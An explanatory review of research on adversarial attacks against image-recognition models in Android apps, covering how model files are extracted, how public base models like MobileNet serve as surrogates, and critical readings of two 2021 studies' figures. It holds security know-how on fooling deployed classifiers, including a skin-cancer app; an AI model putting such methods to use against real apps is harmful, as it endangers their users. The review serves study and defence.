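# Adversarial attacks on Android apps through the public models they are built on

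## How an Android app's image model can be attacked through a public one

Many Android apps use a neural network to recognise what is in a picture, such as a plant, a banknote, a traffic sign or a skin lesion. The network takes in a photograph and computes a label, such as "melanoma" or "stop sign", through a long series of arithmetic steps (layers). Training fits the numbers in these steps (weights) to example pictures. An on-device model is a neural network that an app stores and runs on the phone itself. Developers seldom train one from scratch. They usually start from a base model, a network that a company or research group has trained and released for anyone to download, and adapt it to their own task.

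Between 2021 and 2024, researchers exploited this habit. They slightly altered pictures to fool the public base model, or another stand-in for the app's model, and then fed the same pictures to the models in real apps, which misjudged many of them too. The app versions they tested date from about 2020 to 2022, so the results do not show what the same apps contain today.

### The model file on the phone

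An app that sends each picture to a server needs a connection, has to wait for the answer, costs the developer money for servers and moves private photographs off the phone. Google gives latency, privacy and connectivity as reasons for running models on the phone instead, along with smaller files and lower power use. For years its software for this was TensorFlow Lite, or TFLite, which is both a file format and the program that runs the files. Google renamed it LiteRT in 2024 (Wang, Parikh and colleagues, 2026, *LiteRT*), though the files still end in ".tflite". By Google's own count, in *High-performance ML & GenAI deployment on edge platforms*, more than 100,000 applications use it.

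When an app runs its model on the phone, the developer has to give a copy of the model to every user. An Android app's package is in effect an archive of files, which anyone can download and unpack. Most models are in one of two standard folders inside, according to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025), and the file extension often identifies them. Some developers encrypt the file, but this protects it less than it would on a server, because the phone has to decrypt the model before running it, and whoever controls the phone can then copy it from memory. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites a survey by Sun and colleagues in which 41% of apps with machine learning left their models unprotected, and models could still be extracted from 66% of the apps that did protect them, so about four in five apps were exposed in total. Home-made encryption and unusual software still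 defeat many attempts at extraction, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey by Huang, Zheng and colleagues of attacks and defences for on-device models.

### What developers change in a base model

Training an image model from scratch takes many labelled pictures and a lot of computing. A developer who wants to tell 102 kinds of flower apart may have only a few thousand photographs. Base models such as MobileNet, which Google designed to be small enough for phones, have already been trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled pictures. Their earlier layers turn a picture into features, which are numbers that measure things like texture and shape. These features help to tell flowers apart even though they were not learned for that purpose. Only the last layer, which weighs the features to choose a label, is specific to the original task.

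*Smart App Attack* (Huang and Chen, 2022) describes the adaptation in terms of how many layers stay fixed. The developer copies the first N − 1 layers of an N-layer base model, adds a new final layer with the labels the app needs, and freezes the first F layers so that training doesn't change their weights. In feature extraction, F = N − 1, so only the new final layer is trained. In deeper fine-tuning, F is smaller, so some or all of the copied layers are trained too. Below, "fine-tuned model" means a base model adapted in either way. Feature extraction suits a small set of images and a task close to the original one, while deeper fine-tuning tends to do better with more data and a less similar task.

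The difference matters a lot to an attacker, because a frozen layer in the app has exactly the weights that anyone can download. Huang and Chen built an example on MobileNetV2, which has 156 layers. They froze the 154 layers below the classifier, trained a new classifier, and compared the result with the public original layer by layer. The longest unbroken run of identical layers covered 98.72% of the model. An attacker can read the app's file and make the same comparison to find out which base model the developer started from and roughly how much of it training has changed.

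### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model misjudges it, while a person sees no relevant difference. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the best-known recipe for making one, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label and θ stands for the model's weights. J is the loss, which grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. The method keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attack allows.

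Goodfellow and colleagues used a single weighted sum to explain why such small changes matter. If the input has n values and the weights have average size m, changing each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by ε·m·n. The effect therefore grows with n even though the change to each value stays the same. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a usual size for MobileNet, has 150,528 values, so many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the output. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because its changes cancel out. In their best-known demonstration, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, an image network of the time, gave to a photograph.

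The recipe has held up better than the original explanation for it. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost like weighted sums near an input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported evidence against this. In its tests, the original picture and its adversarial version lay in different linear regions of the network, and the network was less linear along the attack's direction than along a random one. The gradient is still a good guide to a harmful direction, but only near the input.

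Later attacks make up for this in different ways. Iterative attacks, such as the projected gradient descent in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each and pull the picture back whenever the total change exceeds a set limit. Optimisation attacks, as described in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), search for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.

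In the formula above, ε limits the change to any single pixel value, but other attacks limit the total distance between the two pictures or the number of pixels changed. Huang and Chen used an ε of 0.025 for one attack and 20 for another, but these budgets are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly.

The app studies rely on transfer, meaning that an adversarial example made on one model often fools another, even one with a different structure or different training images. Transfer is far from certain in any given case and depends heavily on how similar the two models are.

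### Why the file alone was not thought enough

Researchers classify attacks by what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has its structure and weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only choose inputs and see the model's outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge.

An attacker can read a model's structure and weights from an app's TFLite file, which would normally make the attack white-box, but Huang and Chen classed it as grey-box. The TFLite software only runs a model forwards, from picture to label. It has no function for computing the gradient, which requires working backwards from the loss to the pixels. Google's converter turns a trainable TensorFlow model into a TFLite file, but its old tool for the reverse conversion fell out of use with TensorFlow 1.9.

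The weights and structure determine the gradient, but attackers lacked software to compute it. In principle, they could rebuild a trainable model by hand. Huang and Chen rejected this as a general method because the conversion rules would go out of date and would fail on developers' custom operations. Developers also often quantize their models, storing the weights as 8-bit integers to make the model smaller and faster, and the usual training software cannot compute gradients on those. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, later overcame the obstacle with an automatic conversion.

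Until then, attackers computed adversarial examples on a surrogate, a similar model that they held and could differentiate. The surrogate can be the public base model or a network that the attacker trains to imitate the app's answers. In either case, the attacker relies on the adversarial example transferring to the app's model.

### A worked example

A very small case shows why the choice of surrogate matters. Suppose that the base model has one layer with the weights (2, −1, 1, −2), and that the app's developer has frozen it. The picture has four values, (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4). The layer multiplies and adds:

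2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.5

That value is the feature. The developer's own final layer outputs yes if it is above 0.2 and no otherwise, so the app's answer for this picture is yes.

The attacker downloads the base model and reads the weights. For a plain weighted sum, the gradient is the list of weights. To lower the feature, the attacker moves each value by the budget, say 0.06, in the direction opposite to its weight's sign, so the first and third values go down and the second and fourth go up. Each move lowers the sum by 0.06 times the size of the weight, for a total drop of 0.06 × (2 + 1 + 1 + 2) = 0.36. The feature falls to 0.14, and the answer changes to no.

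Suppose he had picked the wrong public model, one whose weights have the signs (+, +, −, −), and taken a step of the same size against those signs. The two models' signs agree on the first and fourth values, so changing each of those lowers the feature by 0.12. They disagree on the second and third, so changing each of those raises it by 0.06. The net drop of 0.12 leaves the feature at 0.38, and the answer is still yes.

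| Picture | Values | Feature | App's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60, 0.40, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.50 | yes |
| Step computed on the shared layer | 0.54, 0.46, 0.44, 0.46 | 0.14 | no |
| Same step computed on an unrelated model | 0.54, 0.34, 0.56, 0.46 | 0.38 | yes |

A step of 0.05 is enough to reach the threshold with the right signs, but the unrelated model's signs require a step of 0.15, and a change of that size is easier to see. In *Robustness of on-device Models*, Huang, Hu and Chen (2021) call using an unrelated model a blind attack. As a control, they also made images on a randomly chosen public model to find out how much of the effect came from knowing the right one.

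The attack in the example worked because everything below the developer's final layer was public. The attacker never used that layer, and he knew neither that the threshold was 0.2 nor what the answer meant. *Headless Horseman* (2020) describes the same situation with real networks. The attacker knows which public feature extractor the victim used but nothing about the final layer, not even the number of labels. He computes his changes with the final layer that came with the public network, and they still transfer to the victim's model. However, not knowing the final layer can make an attack fail. In the example, the step of 0.06 would have failed if the threshold had been 0.1.

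Unlike the toy example, real models have dozens of layers with nonlinear functions between them, so the gradient changes as the picture changes. The final layer also takes hundreds of features or more as input, and the attacker may push the wrong ones. Deeper fine-tuning also changes the weights taken from the public model. In the toy case, the attack's direction would stay correct if retraining changed only the sizes of the weights, but part of it would be wrong if retraining reversed some signs. Huang and Chen argue that several earlier attacks through public base models work only against feature extraction, so they also tried to reproduce the developer's retraining. Quantization rounds the app's weights, so even a layer nobody retrained differs slightly from the public version.

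### What the attacker can do, and what counts as success

Before the attack, the attacker in these studies can install the app on his own phone, unpack it, study the model for as long as he likes and test thousands of pictures on it. The victim's phone runs the same model, so a picture that fools the copy should work there too. During the attack, he can only present a picture to the victim's model, without touching the phone or the app on it.

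In their 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues call control over the input a strong and less practical assumption, because the user normally decides what the camera sees. To make a stranger's skin-lesion app fail, for example, an attacker must alter the photograph the stranger takes. This difficulty does not arise when the attacker is the app's own user, such as someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter. The attack is also easier when the attacker can place an object in view of the camera, though the changes must then survive being photographed. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works from 2019 to 2025 and found that about a third of the attack papers covered adversarial attacks, but none of the defence papers did. Half of the defences were about theft of the model.

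The studies also measure success in two easily confused ways. One is the sample success rate, the share of altered pictures that the target model misclassifies. Huang and Chen, for example, calculated it from 50 pictures per attack. The rate is meaningful only if the model classified the unaltered pictures correctly. Carlini and Wagner note that a classifier that is right 80% of the time gets a fifth of its pictures wrong without any attack. Huang and Chen therefore used only pictures that the model had classified correctly beforehand.

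The model success rate is the share of models, or of apps, that a study counts as defeated, and it depends on how many altered pictures the study requires a model to misclassify. If ten apps each misclassify one of their ten altered pictures, the sample success rate is 10%. The model success rate is 100% if one misclassified picture is enough to defeat an app, and zero if half of the pictures are required. The two rates also differ in practice. Huang and colleagues reported in 2021 that they had successfully attacked all ten of their apps, with 23% of the altered pictures misclassified.

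## Ten apps attacked with images made on their base models

Huang and colleagues at Monash University in Australia presented the earliest of these studies in May 2021 at ICSE, a software engineering conference. They identified the base model behind each app's own model and used it as the surrogate. They reported that the attack succeeded on all ten apps they tried, and that it worked about three times as often as the same attack with a randomly chosen model as the surrogate. Their table of results supports both claims, though the threshold for counting an attack as successful was very low. The table also raises doubts about some of the test pictures and about the algorithm that scored best.

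### From 62,822 apps to ten models

The researchers downloaded 62,822 apps from Google Play categories where apps often handle images, such as photography, shopping and social. Their software unpacked each app, looked for files with the usual TFLite names and ran each one on random data to weed out broken files. It found 267 working models in 101 apps. Photography apps contained 108 of the models, and 255 of the 267 were convolutional networks, the usual kind for images.

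Most of these models were of no use for the study, because 182 were identical copies of models from Google Mobile Vision, a ready-made toolkit. Huang and colleagues compared the remaining 85 with the 91 models on TensorFlow Hub, Google's public collection of trained models, and judged 43 of them to be fine-tuned from a model there. Of these, 24 were image classifiers, which give a whole picture one label, and 21 of the 24 came from MobileNet (version 1 or 2). The others located objects in a picture (11), divided a picture into regions (7) or estimated a person's pose (1). They attacked ten of the 21 MobileNet classifiers, and call the ten representative but don't explain how they chose them.

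They also report the share of fine-tuned models inconsistently. In their results, 43 of the 85 models, or 50.59%, are more than 80% similar in structure to a model on TensorFlow Hub. In their introduction and conclusion, the share is 61.18%, which would be 52 models. In the results, 52 is the number of models that resemble models in other apps, so the higher percentage probably comes from confusing the two counts, and 50.59% is the safer figure.

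### Two similarity scores

To find a model's base, the researchers needed a measure of how alike two models are. They used two. Structural similarity compares the layers' descriptions and ignores the weights. Each model becomes a list with one entry per layer, and each entry holds the layer's name, its shape and the type of number it uses. The software then finds the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest series of entries that appears in both lists in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score is

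structural similarity = 2 × L_match / L_total

where L_match is the length of that series and L_total is the number of layers in the two models added together. Two models with identical lists score 1.

Parametric similarity compares the weights, and the researchers computed it only for pairs with a structural similarity of at least 0.8. The software subtracts one model's weights from the other's, layer by layer, and marks a layer as the same only if the result is zero. The score is

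parametric similarity = N_true / N_total

where N_true is the length of the longest unbroken run of identical layers and N_total is the number of layers compared.

Suppose a developer copies the first 29 layers of a 30-layer base model and adds a new final layer. The structural similarity is 2 × 29 / 60, or 0.97. If he trains only the new layer, the parametric similarity is 29/30, also 0.97. If he also retrains the top 15 copied layers, only the first 14 still match, so the parametric similarity drops to 14/30, or 0.47, while the structural similarity stays at 0.97. The parametric similarity would also be 0.47 if he retrained only the fifteenth copied layer, because the longest run of matching layers would still be 14. Parametric similarity is therefore a rough guide to how much a developer has changed. A layer that training barely changed also lowers the score as much as one that it changed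 completely.

The table describing the ten chosen models has one column headed "Similarity", and Huang and colleagues don't specify which of the two scores it holds. It is almost certainly parametric similarity. They attack only models that are more than 80% similar to a public one, and they write that the ten come from the 43 models that passed this mark on structure. Yet seven of the ten values in the column are below 80%, the lowest at 29.79%. The two highest values, 96.67% and 98.46%, also fit parametric similarity, because they belong to models that, the researchers explain, only add a classification layer to MobileNetV2. Both values are close to the 98.72% of Huang and Chen's example model.

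On this reading, retraining or quantization had changed at least some of the public weights in most of the ten apps.

### The attack and its control

For each of the ten models, the researchers manually collected ten pictures from the internet that suited the app's task, such as ten kinds of plant for a plant identifier. They ran eleven attack algorithms on each picture, using the base model as the surrogate, and then ran the app's model on the altered pictures. This made 110 altered pictures per app and 1,100 in all.

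The eleven algorithms work in quite different ways:

- The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, while the basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) take many. The study ran BIM and PGD in an L∞ version, with a limit on each pixel value, and an L2 version, with a limit on the total distance.
- DeepFool, DDN and the boundary attack look for the smallest change that fools the surrogate.
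- NewtonFool uses gradients to lower the surrogate's confidence in the original label.
- Salt-and-pepper noise adds random dots to the picture.
- The study's "inversion attack" scored best, and it is unclear what it did.

The researchers gave each algorithm its own budget, so the table doesn't compare them on equal terms. The L2 version of PGD had a budget of 12 and the L2 version of BIM a budget of 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the other budgets suggest, a distance of 12 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a MobileNet picture changes each value by about 0.03, while a distance of 1 changes each by less than 0.003. PGD's higher score (0.29 against 0.17) may be due more to its larger budget than to its method.

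Two researchers with machine learning experience then looked at the altered pictures. A picture counted as a success only if the app's model misjudged it and people could not tell it had been modified. Huang and colleagues don't report how many pictures the judges rejected or how often they disagreed. They also write that their software kept adjusting the budget during the attack to find the most effective setting, but they don't explain whether it did so on the same ten pictures they later scored. If it did, the reported success rates are somewhat too high.

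The paper also doesn't specify which labels the attack used. The gradient formula needs each picture's correct label, but MobileNet's ImageNet labels don't include types of skin cancer or Pokémon. Presumably the attack pushed each picture away from the label MobileNet gave it, which can still work because the app's model shares MobileNet's features.

The control was the blind attack, which used a random public model as the surrogate. But 21 of the 24 fine-tuned classifiers in the paper's own collection came from MobileNet, so an attacker who never opened the app's file could guess MobileNet and be right most of the time. Comparing against a random choice therefore probably overstates how much an attacker gains by inspecting the file.

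### Results by app

The table below orders the ten apps by their similarity to the base model. Both average success rates are means over the eleven algorithms, and the last column gives the highest rate any one algorithm reached when the base model was known.

| App | What it identifies | Similarity (%) | Success, base model known | Success, blind attack | Best single algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
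| Palm Doctor | skin cancers | 98.46 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.9 |
| My Pokemon | Pokémon | 96.67 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.7 |
| Bei Ke | scenes | 81.27 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.7 |
| QQ browser | plants | 74.96 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Image Checker | ImageNet categories | 48.03 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Taobao | products | 47.02 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Baidu Image | flowers | 46.61 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| iQIYI | actors | 45.55 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.2 |
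| Tencent Map | road conditions | 44.97 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Fresh Fruits | rotten fruit | 29.79 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Average | | | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.5 |

On average, the attack fooled the apps' models with 23% of the altered pictures when the researchers knew the base model and with 7% when they didn't. The blind attack never fooled the models in six of the ten apps. Huang and colleagues report that the informed attack did as well as the blind one or better in 99% of the 110 pairings of an app with an algorithm. It did better in 71 pairings, tied in 38 and did worse in one. In 26 of the ties, neither attack fooled the model even once.

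The attacks' success varied widely among the safety-related apps. The skin-cancer model was the most vulnerable of the ten, while the road-condition model, whose file name suggests that it detects potholes, was the second least vulnerable. Huang and colleagues write that the average success rate per app ranged from 0.08 to 0.57, but their table has two lower values, 0.07 for road conditions and 0.04 for rotten fruit. They may have taken 0.08 from the table's averages per algorithm, where it is the lowest value.

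### Counting an app as attacked

Huang and colleagues report successful attacks on all ten apps, but they set no minimum number of misjudged pictures, so an app counted if it misjudged a single altered picture from any of the eleven algorithms. The rotten-fruit app misjudged only four of 110 altered pictures. Three of the ten made with the inversion attack fooled it, as did one of the ten made with the L∞ version of BIM, and none from the other nine algorithms did.

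Fewer apps would count as defeated under a stricter threshold. If an app had to misclassify at least half of its ten pictures under at least one algorithm, six of the ten apps would count. If it had to misclassify half on average across all the algorithms, only the skin-cancer app would.

A real attacker can try every algorithm on their own copy of the app and keep the one that works, so the best algorithm matters more than the average one. By that measure the apps look weaker, with an average success rate of 0.5. This is somewhat too high as a forecast, because it comes from picking the best of eleven results on the same ten pictures, and the best result may be partly due to luck.

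Ten pictures is also a small test. An algorithm that fools an app with a fifth of all pictures would still fail on all ten about one time in nine, so a zero in the table doesn't show that an app is safe. Testing eleven algorithms doesn't make up for this, because they all start from the same ten pictures.

### Pictures the apps may have misjudged anyway

Huang and colleagues define an adversarial example as one made from a picture that the model classifies correctly, but in describing the experiment they don't mention checking this for the pictures they collected.

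Their table suggests that some pictures would have failed such a check. With the blind attack, the Pokémon app misjudged two of its ten pictures under each of the eleven algorithms, and the skin-cancer app misjudged three under ten of them and four under the other. If the alterations were causing the errors, methods as different as a tiny boundary-seeking change and scattered dots would be unlikely to produce such similar counts. Even with the right base model, the Pokémon app misjudged two pictures and the skin-cancer app three under the three algorithms that look for the smallest change, and the plant app had a similar minimum of one. The most likely explanation is that the apps misjudged these pictures before anyone altered them. Alternatively, the apps may have been so close to misjudging them that almost any change was enough, in which case the attack still deserves little credit.

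If one plant picture, two Pokémon pictures and three skin pictures were already misclassified before the attack, excluding them would lower the success rate from 0.57 to 0.39 for the skin-cancer app, from 0.45 to 0.32 for the Pokémon app and from 0.27 to 0.19 for the plant app. The overall rate would fall from 0.23 to 0.18. The blind attack's rate would fall from 0.07 to less than 0.01, meaning that images made on a random public model had almost no effect. The attack would then be less effective than reported, but the results would more strongly support the researchers' main point that the attacker needs the right base model.

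In *Towards Black-box Attacks on Deep Learning Apps*, Cao, Fan and colleagues (2021) closed this gap in the method by testing the same ten apps with much larger sets of pictures and counting only the pictures that the app had first classified correctly.

### Similarity and success

The researchers also found that apps closer to their base model were easier to fool, as one would expect when the attack images are made on the base model. Across the ten apps, the correlation between similarity to the base model and average attack success was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

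The finding doesn't depend on the doubtful pictures. They could have inflated this correlation, because they belong to three of the four apps most similar to their base models, but leaving them out as above only reduces it to 0.89.

The relationship between similarity and success rate is based on ten apps, and their similarities are unevenly spread. Five have similarities between 44.97% and 48.03%, but their success rates range from 0.07 to 0.26, so nearly equal similarity can go with very different success rates. Huang and colleagues write that success grows quickly as similarity rises from 40% to 50%, slowly from 50% to 80%, and quickly again after that. But only one app, the plant identifier, lies between 50% and 80%, and one app isn't enough to show that growth slows there.

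Image Checker, one of the five clustered apps, sorts pictures into ImageNet's own categories, and its model file is called "mobilenet_v1_1.0_224_quant", which looks like the name of an ordinary downloaded MobileNet. If the developer had used the public model unchanged, it should have scored 100% against the original, and the attack would have amounted to a white-box one. The table instead gives it 48.03%, with an attack success rate of 0.26. Either the developer retrained the model, or the researchers compared it with a different version of MobileNet and so also attacked it through the wrong surrogate.

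Similarity to the base model doesn't fully predict how well the attack works, because the task matters as well as the number of shared layers. Huang and Chen later tried the 2021 method on three MobileNetV2 models of their own. Each had only a new classifier on top, which made it about as close to the base as a fine-tuned model can be. Using only correctly classified pictures, they fooled the everyday-object model with 6% of the pictures, the flower model with 14% and the traffic-sign model with 34%.

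Based on the correlation, Huang and colleagues advised developers to change both the structure and the weights of a base model as much as possible, especially a common one like MobileNet. The results from the ten apps support this advice, but a developer with few labelled pictures can hardly follow it.

### The algorithm that scored best

The three algorithms that look for the smallest change that fools the surrogate were among the four lowest-scoring. The boundary attack averaged 0.08, and DDN and DeepFool averaged 0.09 each, barely above the 0.06 that each of the three got as a blind attack. An image that only just fools the surrogate can easily fail on the app's model if that model has a slightly different boundary. The L∞ version of BIM, which can use its whole budget to push the image well past the surrogate's boundary, averaged 0.39.

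The inversion attack scored highest, at 0.40, and Huang and colleagues call it the most threatening of the eleven. They write that it was the only one to work on all ten apps, although by their table the L∞ version of BIM did too. More seriously, their descriptions of the attack don't agree. In their background section, they describe it as extracting information about a model's training data from its predictions, and they cite a paper on that kind of attack. That is a privacy attack, which doesn't aim to make a model misjudge a picture. In their results, they describe it as using gradient descent to revise the altered picture repeatedly until the model's confidence rises.

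A third possibility is that the names in the table refer to attacks in Foolbox, a free library of attack code, because all eleven match attacks there. Huang and colleagues don't name the software they used, so the match is only circumstantial evidence. Foolbox's inversion attack inverts a picture's pixel values to make a negative, without using gradients or confidence scores. The library's documentation credits the idea to *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2017), which showed that image classifiers are much less accurate on negatives than on ordinary pictures.

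The reported numbers don't fit this version well either. Anyone would notice a full negative, so the two judges should have rejected every picture. The software could have kept the change small by scaling it down to fit the study's budget of 10. For a picture whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that budget covers about a twentieth of the distance to the negative, which would look like a slight loss of contrast. But a negative depends only on the picture, not on the model, so the informed and blind attacks should have produced the same altered pictures and the same success rate. The rates in the table are 0.40 and 0.07. Some other difference between the two runs, such as the range of pixel values that each surrogate expects, would have to explain the gap.

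Salt-and-pepper noise raises a milder form of the same question. Foolbox's version adds random dots until the surrogate misjudges the picture, so the surrogate affects how much noise is added but not where. Yet on the scene-recognition app, this attack fooled the model with seven of ten pictures when the researchers used the right base model as the surrogate and with none when they used a random one. The right base model may have tolerated more noise before it failed, which would have made its pictures noisier.

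The study's main result holds without the inversion attack. The other ten algorithms average 0.21 with the base model known and 0.07 without. But the ranking at the top can't be relied on, and neither can the defences that Huang and colleagues derive from it. They recommend two defences against attacks like inversion: blurring the confidence values that a model gives out, and differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one training example can affect the model. Both make it harder to recover training data from a model's answers. Neither does much to stop an attacker who makes his pictures on the public base model, because he doesn't need the app's confidence values or its training data.

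## The same ten apps attacked with models trained on their answers

Huang and colleagues had to read an app's model file to find its base model, and a developer can make that harder by encrypting the file. In the same year, Cao and colleagues, at ShanghaiTech University and four other universities, attacked the same ten apps without looking at the models' structure or weights. They fed pictures to each app's model, recorded its answers and trained a surrogate model on those answers. Researchers had already attacked online image-recognition services this way.

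Pictures altered using these surrogates fooled the apps' models 66.60% of the time on average, which Cao and colleagues report is 27.63% better than the base-model attack. They also used a different type of network as the surrogate, so training on the apps' answers may account for only part of the gain.

### Training the student

Cao and colleagues call the app's model the teacher and the surrogate the student. The attacker first collects pictures that suit the app's task. He uses the app to learn what it recognises and reads its code to find the picture size and number format the model expects.

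The app's own model then labels the pictures. To do this, the researchers added a small screen to a copy of the app. The screen loads the model with the same commands the app uses, runs it on each picture and records the highest-scoring label.

The attacker trains an ordinary image network, the student, on the pictures and the app's recorded labels. The student learns to copy the app's mistakes too, such as labelling a tulip a rose, which helps the attacker because he wants a close copy. He has the student's weights, so he can use its gradients to alter new pictures to fool it, then try those pictures on the app's model.

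The student learns only from the top label, so blurring the model's confidence values, as Huang and colleagues advised, would not hinder this attack either.

The attacker needs suitable pictures, often thousands. Cao and colleagues found public collections for eight of the ten apps, such as HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion photographs, for the skin-cancer app. They gathered pictures from Google Images for the plant and actor apps. They used ImageNet for three apps and estimate that training on it takes more than a week on a computer with eight graphics processors. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022) later trained substitute models for other apps. *Single-Class Target-Specific Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2023) applied the same labelling method to Bei Ke, the scene-recognition app among the ten, also using ImageNet pictures.

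### A stricter measure of success

Cao and colleagues split each collection four to one. They trained the student on the larger part and made adversarial examples from the smaller part, the test set. The success rate is

p = Q / T

where T is the number of test pictures that the app's model classified correctly before any change, and Q is the number of those that it misclassified afterwards. Pictures that the app got wrong from the start, which probably inflated some of the first study's figures, don't enter the calculation.

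The first study used ten pictures to test the rotten-fruit app, while this one used about 2,720, taken from a collection of about 13,600. T was 2,657, so the app classified about 98% of the test pictures correctly. This suggests that the developer trained the model on the same public collection, or one much like it, which would make the student's task easier.

The pictures collected from the web had no correct labels, and it is unclear how the researchers decided which ones the app had classified correctly. They may have treated the app's own answer as correct. T would then include every picture, and Q would count every change of answer as a success, though the alteration would still have caused each one.

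Cao and colleagues describe no panel of judges like the one in the first study, and rely instead on a cap on the size of the changes to keep them hard to see. They also fed the altered pictures straight to the model, so the rates don't show how many would still work when photographed through the app's camera. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, found other black-box attacks less effective on real cloud services than research papers had reported, and attributed the difference to several common mistakes.

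### Which student, how many pictures, how large a change

Before attacking all ten apps, the researchers varied one part of the method at a time. They report figures for one app per experiment and say the other apps followed the same trend.

They first trained 16 different students on the fruit app's answers and attacked with one algorithm, MIFGSM. This is the iterative method with momentum, so each step carries over part of the direction of earlier steps.

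| Student family | Students tried | Average success (%) | Lowest to highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks, including MobileNetV2 | 4 | 29.40 | 23.97–32.86 |
| ResNets | 5 | 35.28 | 33.68–37.79 |
| DenseNets | 3 | 37.82 | 36.88–38.92 |
| VGGs | 4 | 51.44 | 47.42–56.57 |

The student's network family seems to matter more than its size. Cao and colleagues conclude that a more complex student imitates the app better and so produces pictures that transfer better. The VGGs, an older family of image networks, have three to four times as many weights as the ResNets and DenseNets. But the five ResNets range from 18 to 152 layers, and their success rates differ by only about four percentage points. If complexity were the cause, the deepest should have done much better than the shallowest. The results also don't show that the VGGs were better imitators, because the researchers report only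 success rates for this experiment, not how often each student agreed with the app. Pictures made on a VGG may transfer better even if the VGG imitates the app no better than other students do.

The second experiment varied the number of pictures used to train a VGG student for the flower app. With 367 pictures, the attack fooled the app's model 28.28% of the time. The rate rose quickly with more pictures and then levelled off. The student's accuracy followed a similar curve, rising from 19.59% before this training, about what guessing among the five kinds of flower would give, to 86.02% with 687 pictures, after which it hardly improved. An attacker may therefore need hundreds of pictures rather than many thousands, at least for a task with few labels.

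This experiment also gives the best evidence that the app's answers are useful. Attacks made on taught students were two to four times as successful as those made on the untaught student. Both used the same type of network, so the difference comes from the teaching.

The third experiment compared seven algorithms on the fruit app with budgets from 4/255 to 20/255 per pixel value, or about 0.016 to 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives each algorithm's lowest and highest success rate. All seven did best with the largest budget.

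| Algorithm | How it differs | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | one step | 23 | 49 |
| RFGSM | random start, then one step | 2 | 49 |
| FFGSM | a faster variant with a random start | 22 | 52 |
| TPGD | many steps, different loss | 21 | 41 |
| BIM | many steps | 34 | 63 |
| PGD | many steps from a random start | 34 | 63 |
| MIFGSM | many steps with momentum | 34 | 71 |

The budget mattered as much as the algorithm, since most of the seven algorithms were roughly twice as successful with the largest budget as with the smallest. Cao and colleagues judged that people could see changes of 16/255 or more, and they recommend budgets between 8/255 and 16/255. They also recommend BIM and PGD at 16/255 or more because those two alter pictures less visibly than MIFGSM, but this doesn't fit their statement that people can see changes of that size. MIFGSM reached its 71% with a budget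 they consider too large.

### Results on the ten apps

For the main test, Cao and colleagues used an 11-layer VGG student for every app and attacked with MIFGSM at a budget of 12/255. The success rates ranged from 34.98% to 91.10%. They show the individual rates in a bar chart, but their text doesn't name the apps with the lowest and highest rates.

They report that they attacked all ten apps successfully. This claim is much stronger than the same claim in the first study, which counted an attack as successful if the app misjudged a single picture. Here, all ten apps would still count as defeated if an attack had to make the app misjudge a third of the test pictures.

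The student attack beat the base-model attack on eight apps, by 8.27% to 50.03% (36.79% on average), and lost on the other two. The researchers attribute the two losses to the base-model attacker's ability to compare weights and structure, but that attacker has the same ability for all ten apps. A more specific explanation would be that the two apps are very close to their base models, as the skin-cancer and Pokémon apps are, but the researchers don't name the two apps in the text.

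### What the 27.63% means

Cao and colleagues write that their approach outperforms others by 27.63%, which could mean percentage points or a relative gain. The base-model attack averaged 38.97% (66.60 − 27.63) if they mean points, or 52.18% (66.60 / 1.2763) if they mean a relative gain.

The other figures fit the first reading. An average lead of 36.79 points on eight apps adds up to 294.3 points, and an average lead of 27.63 points on all ten adds up to 276.3. The student attack must then have trailed on the other two apps by 18 points in total, or an average of 9 each, which is plausible. With a baseline of 52.18%, it would have had to trail by an average of about 75 points on those two apps, which is impossible because its lowest rate was 34.98% and the base-model attack would have needed a rate above 100%. A baseline of 52.18% could be right only if the leads on the eight apps were relative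 gains too, and even then it would be well above the average for any algorithm in the first study, none of which exceeded 40%.

So the claim almost certainly means 27.63 percentage points over a baseline of 38.97%, a relative improvement of about 71% for the student attack. *Cheating your apps* (2024), the journal version of the study, repeats both the 66.60% and the 27.63% in its abstract.

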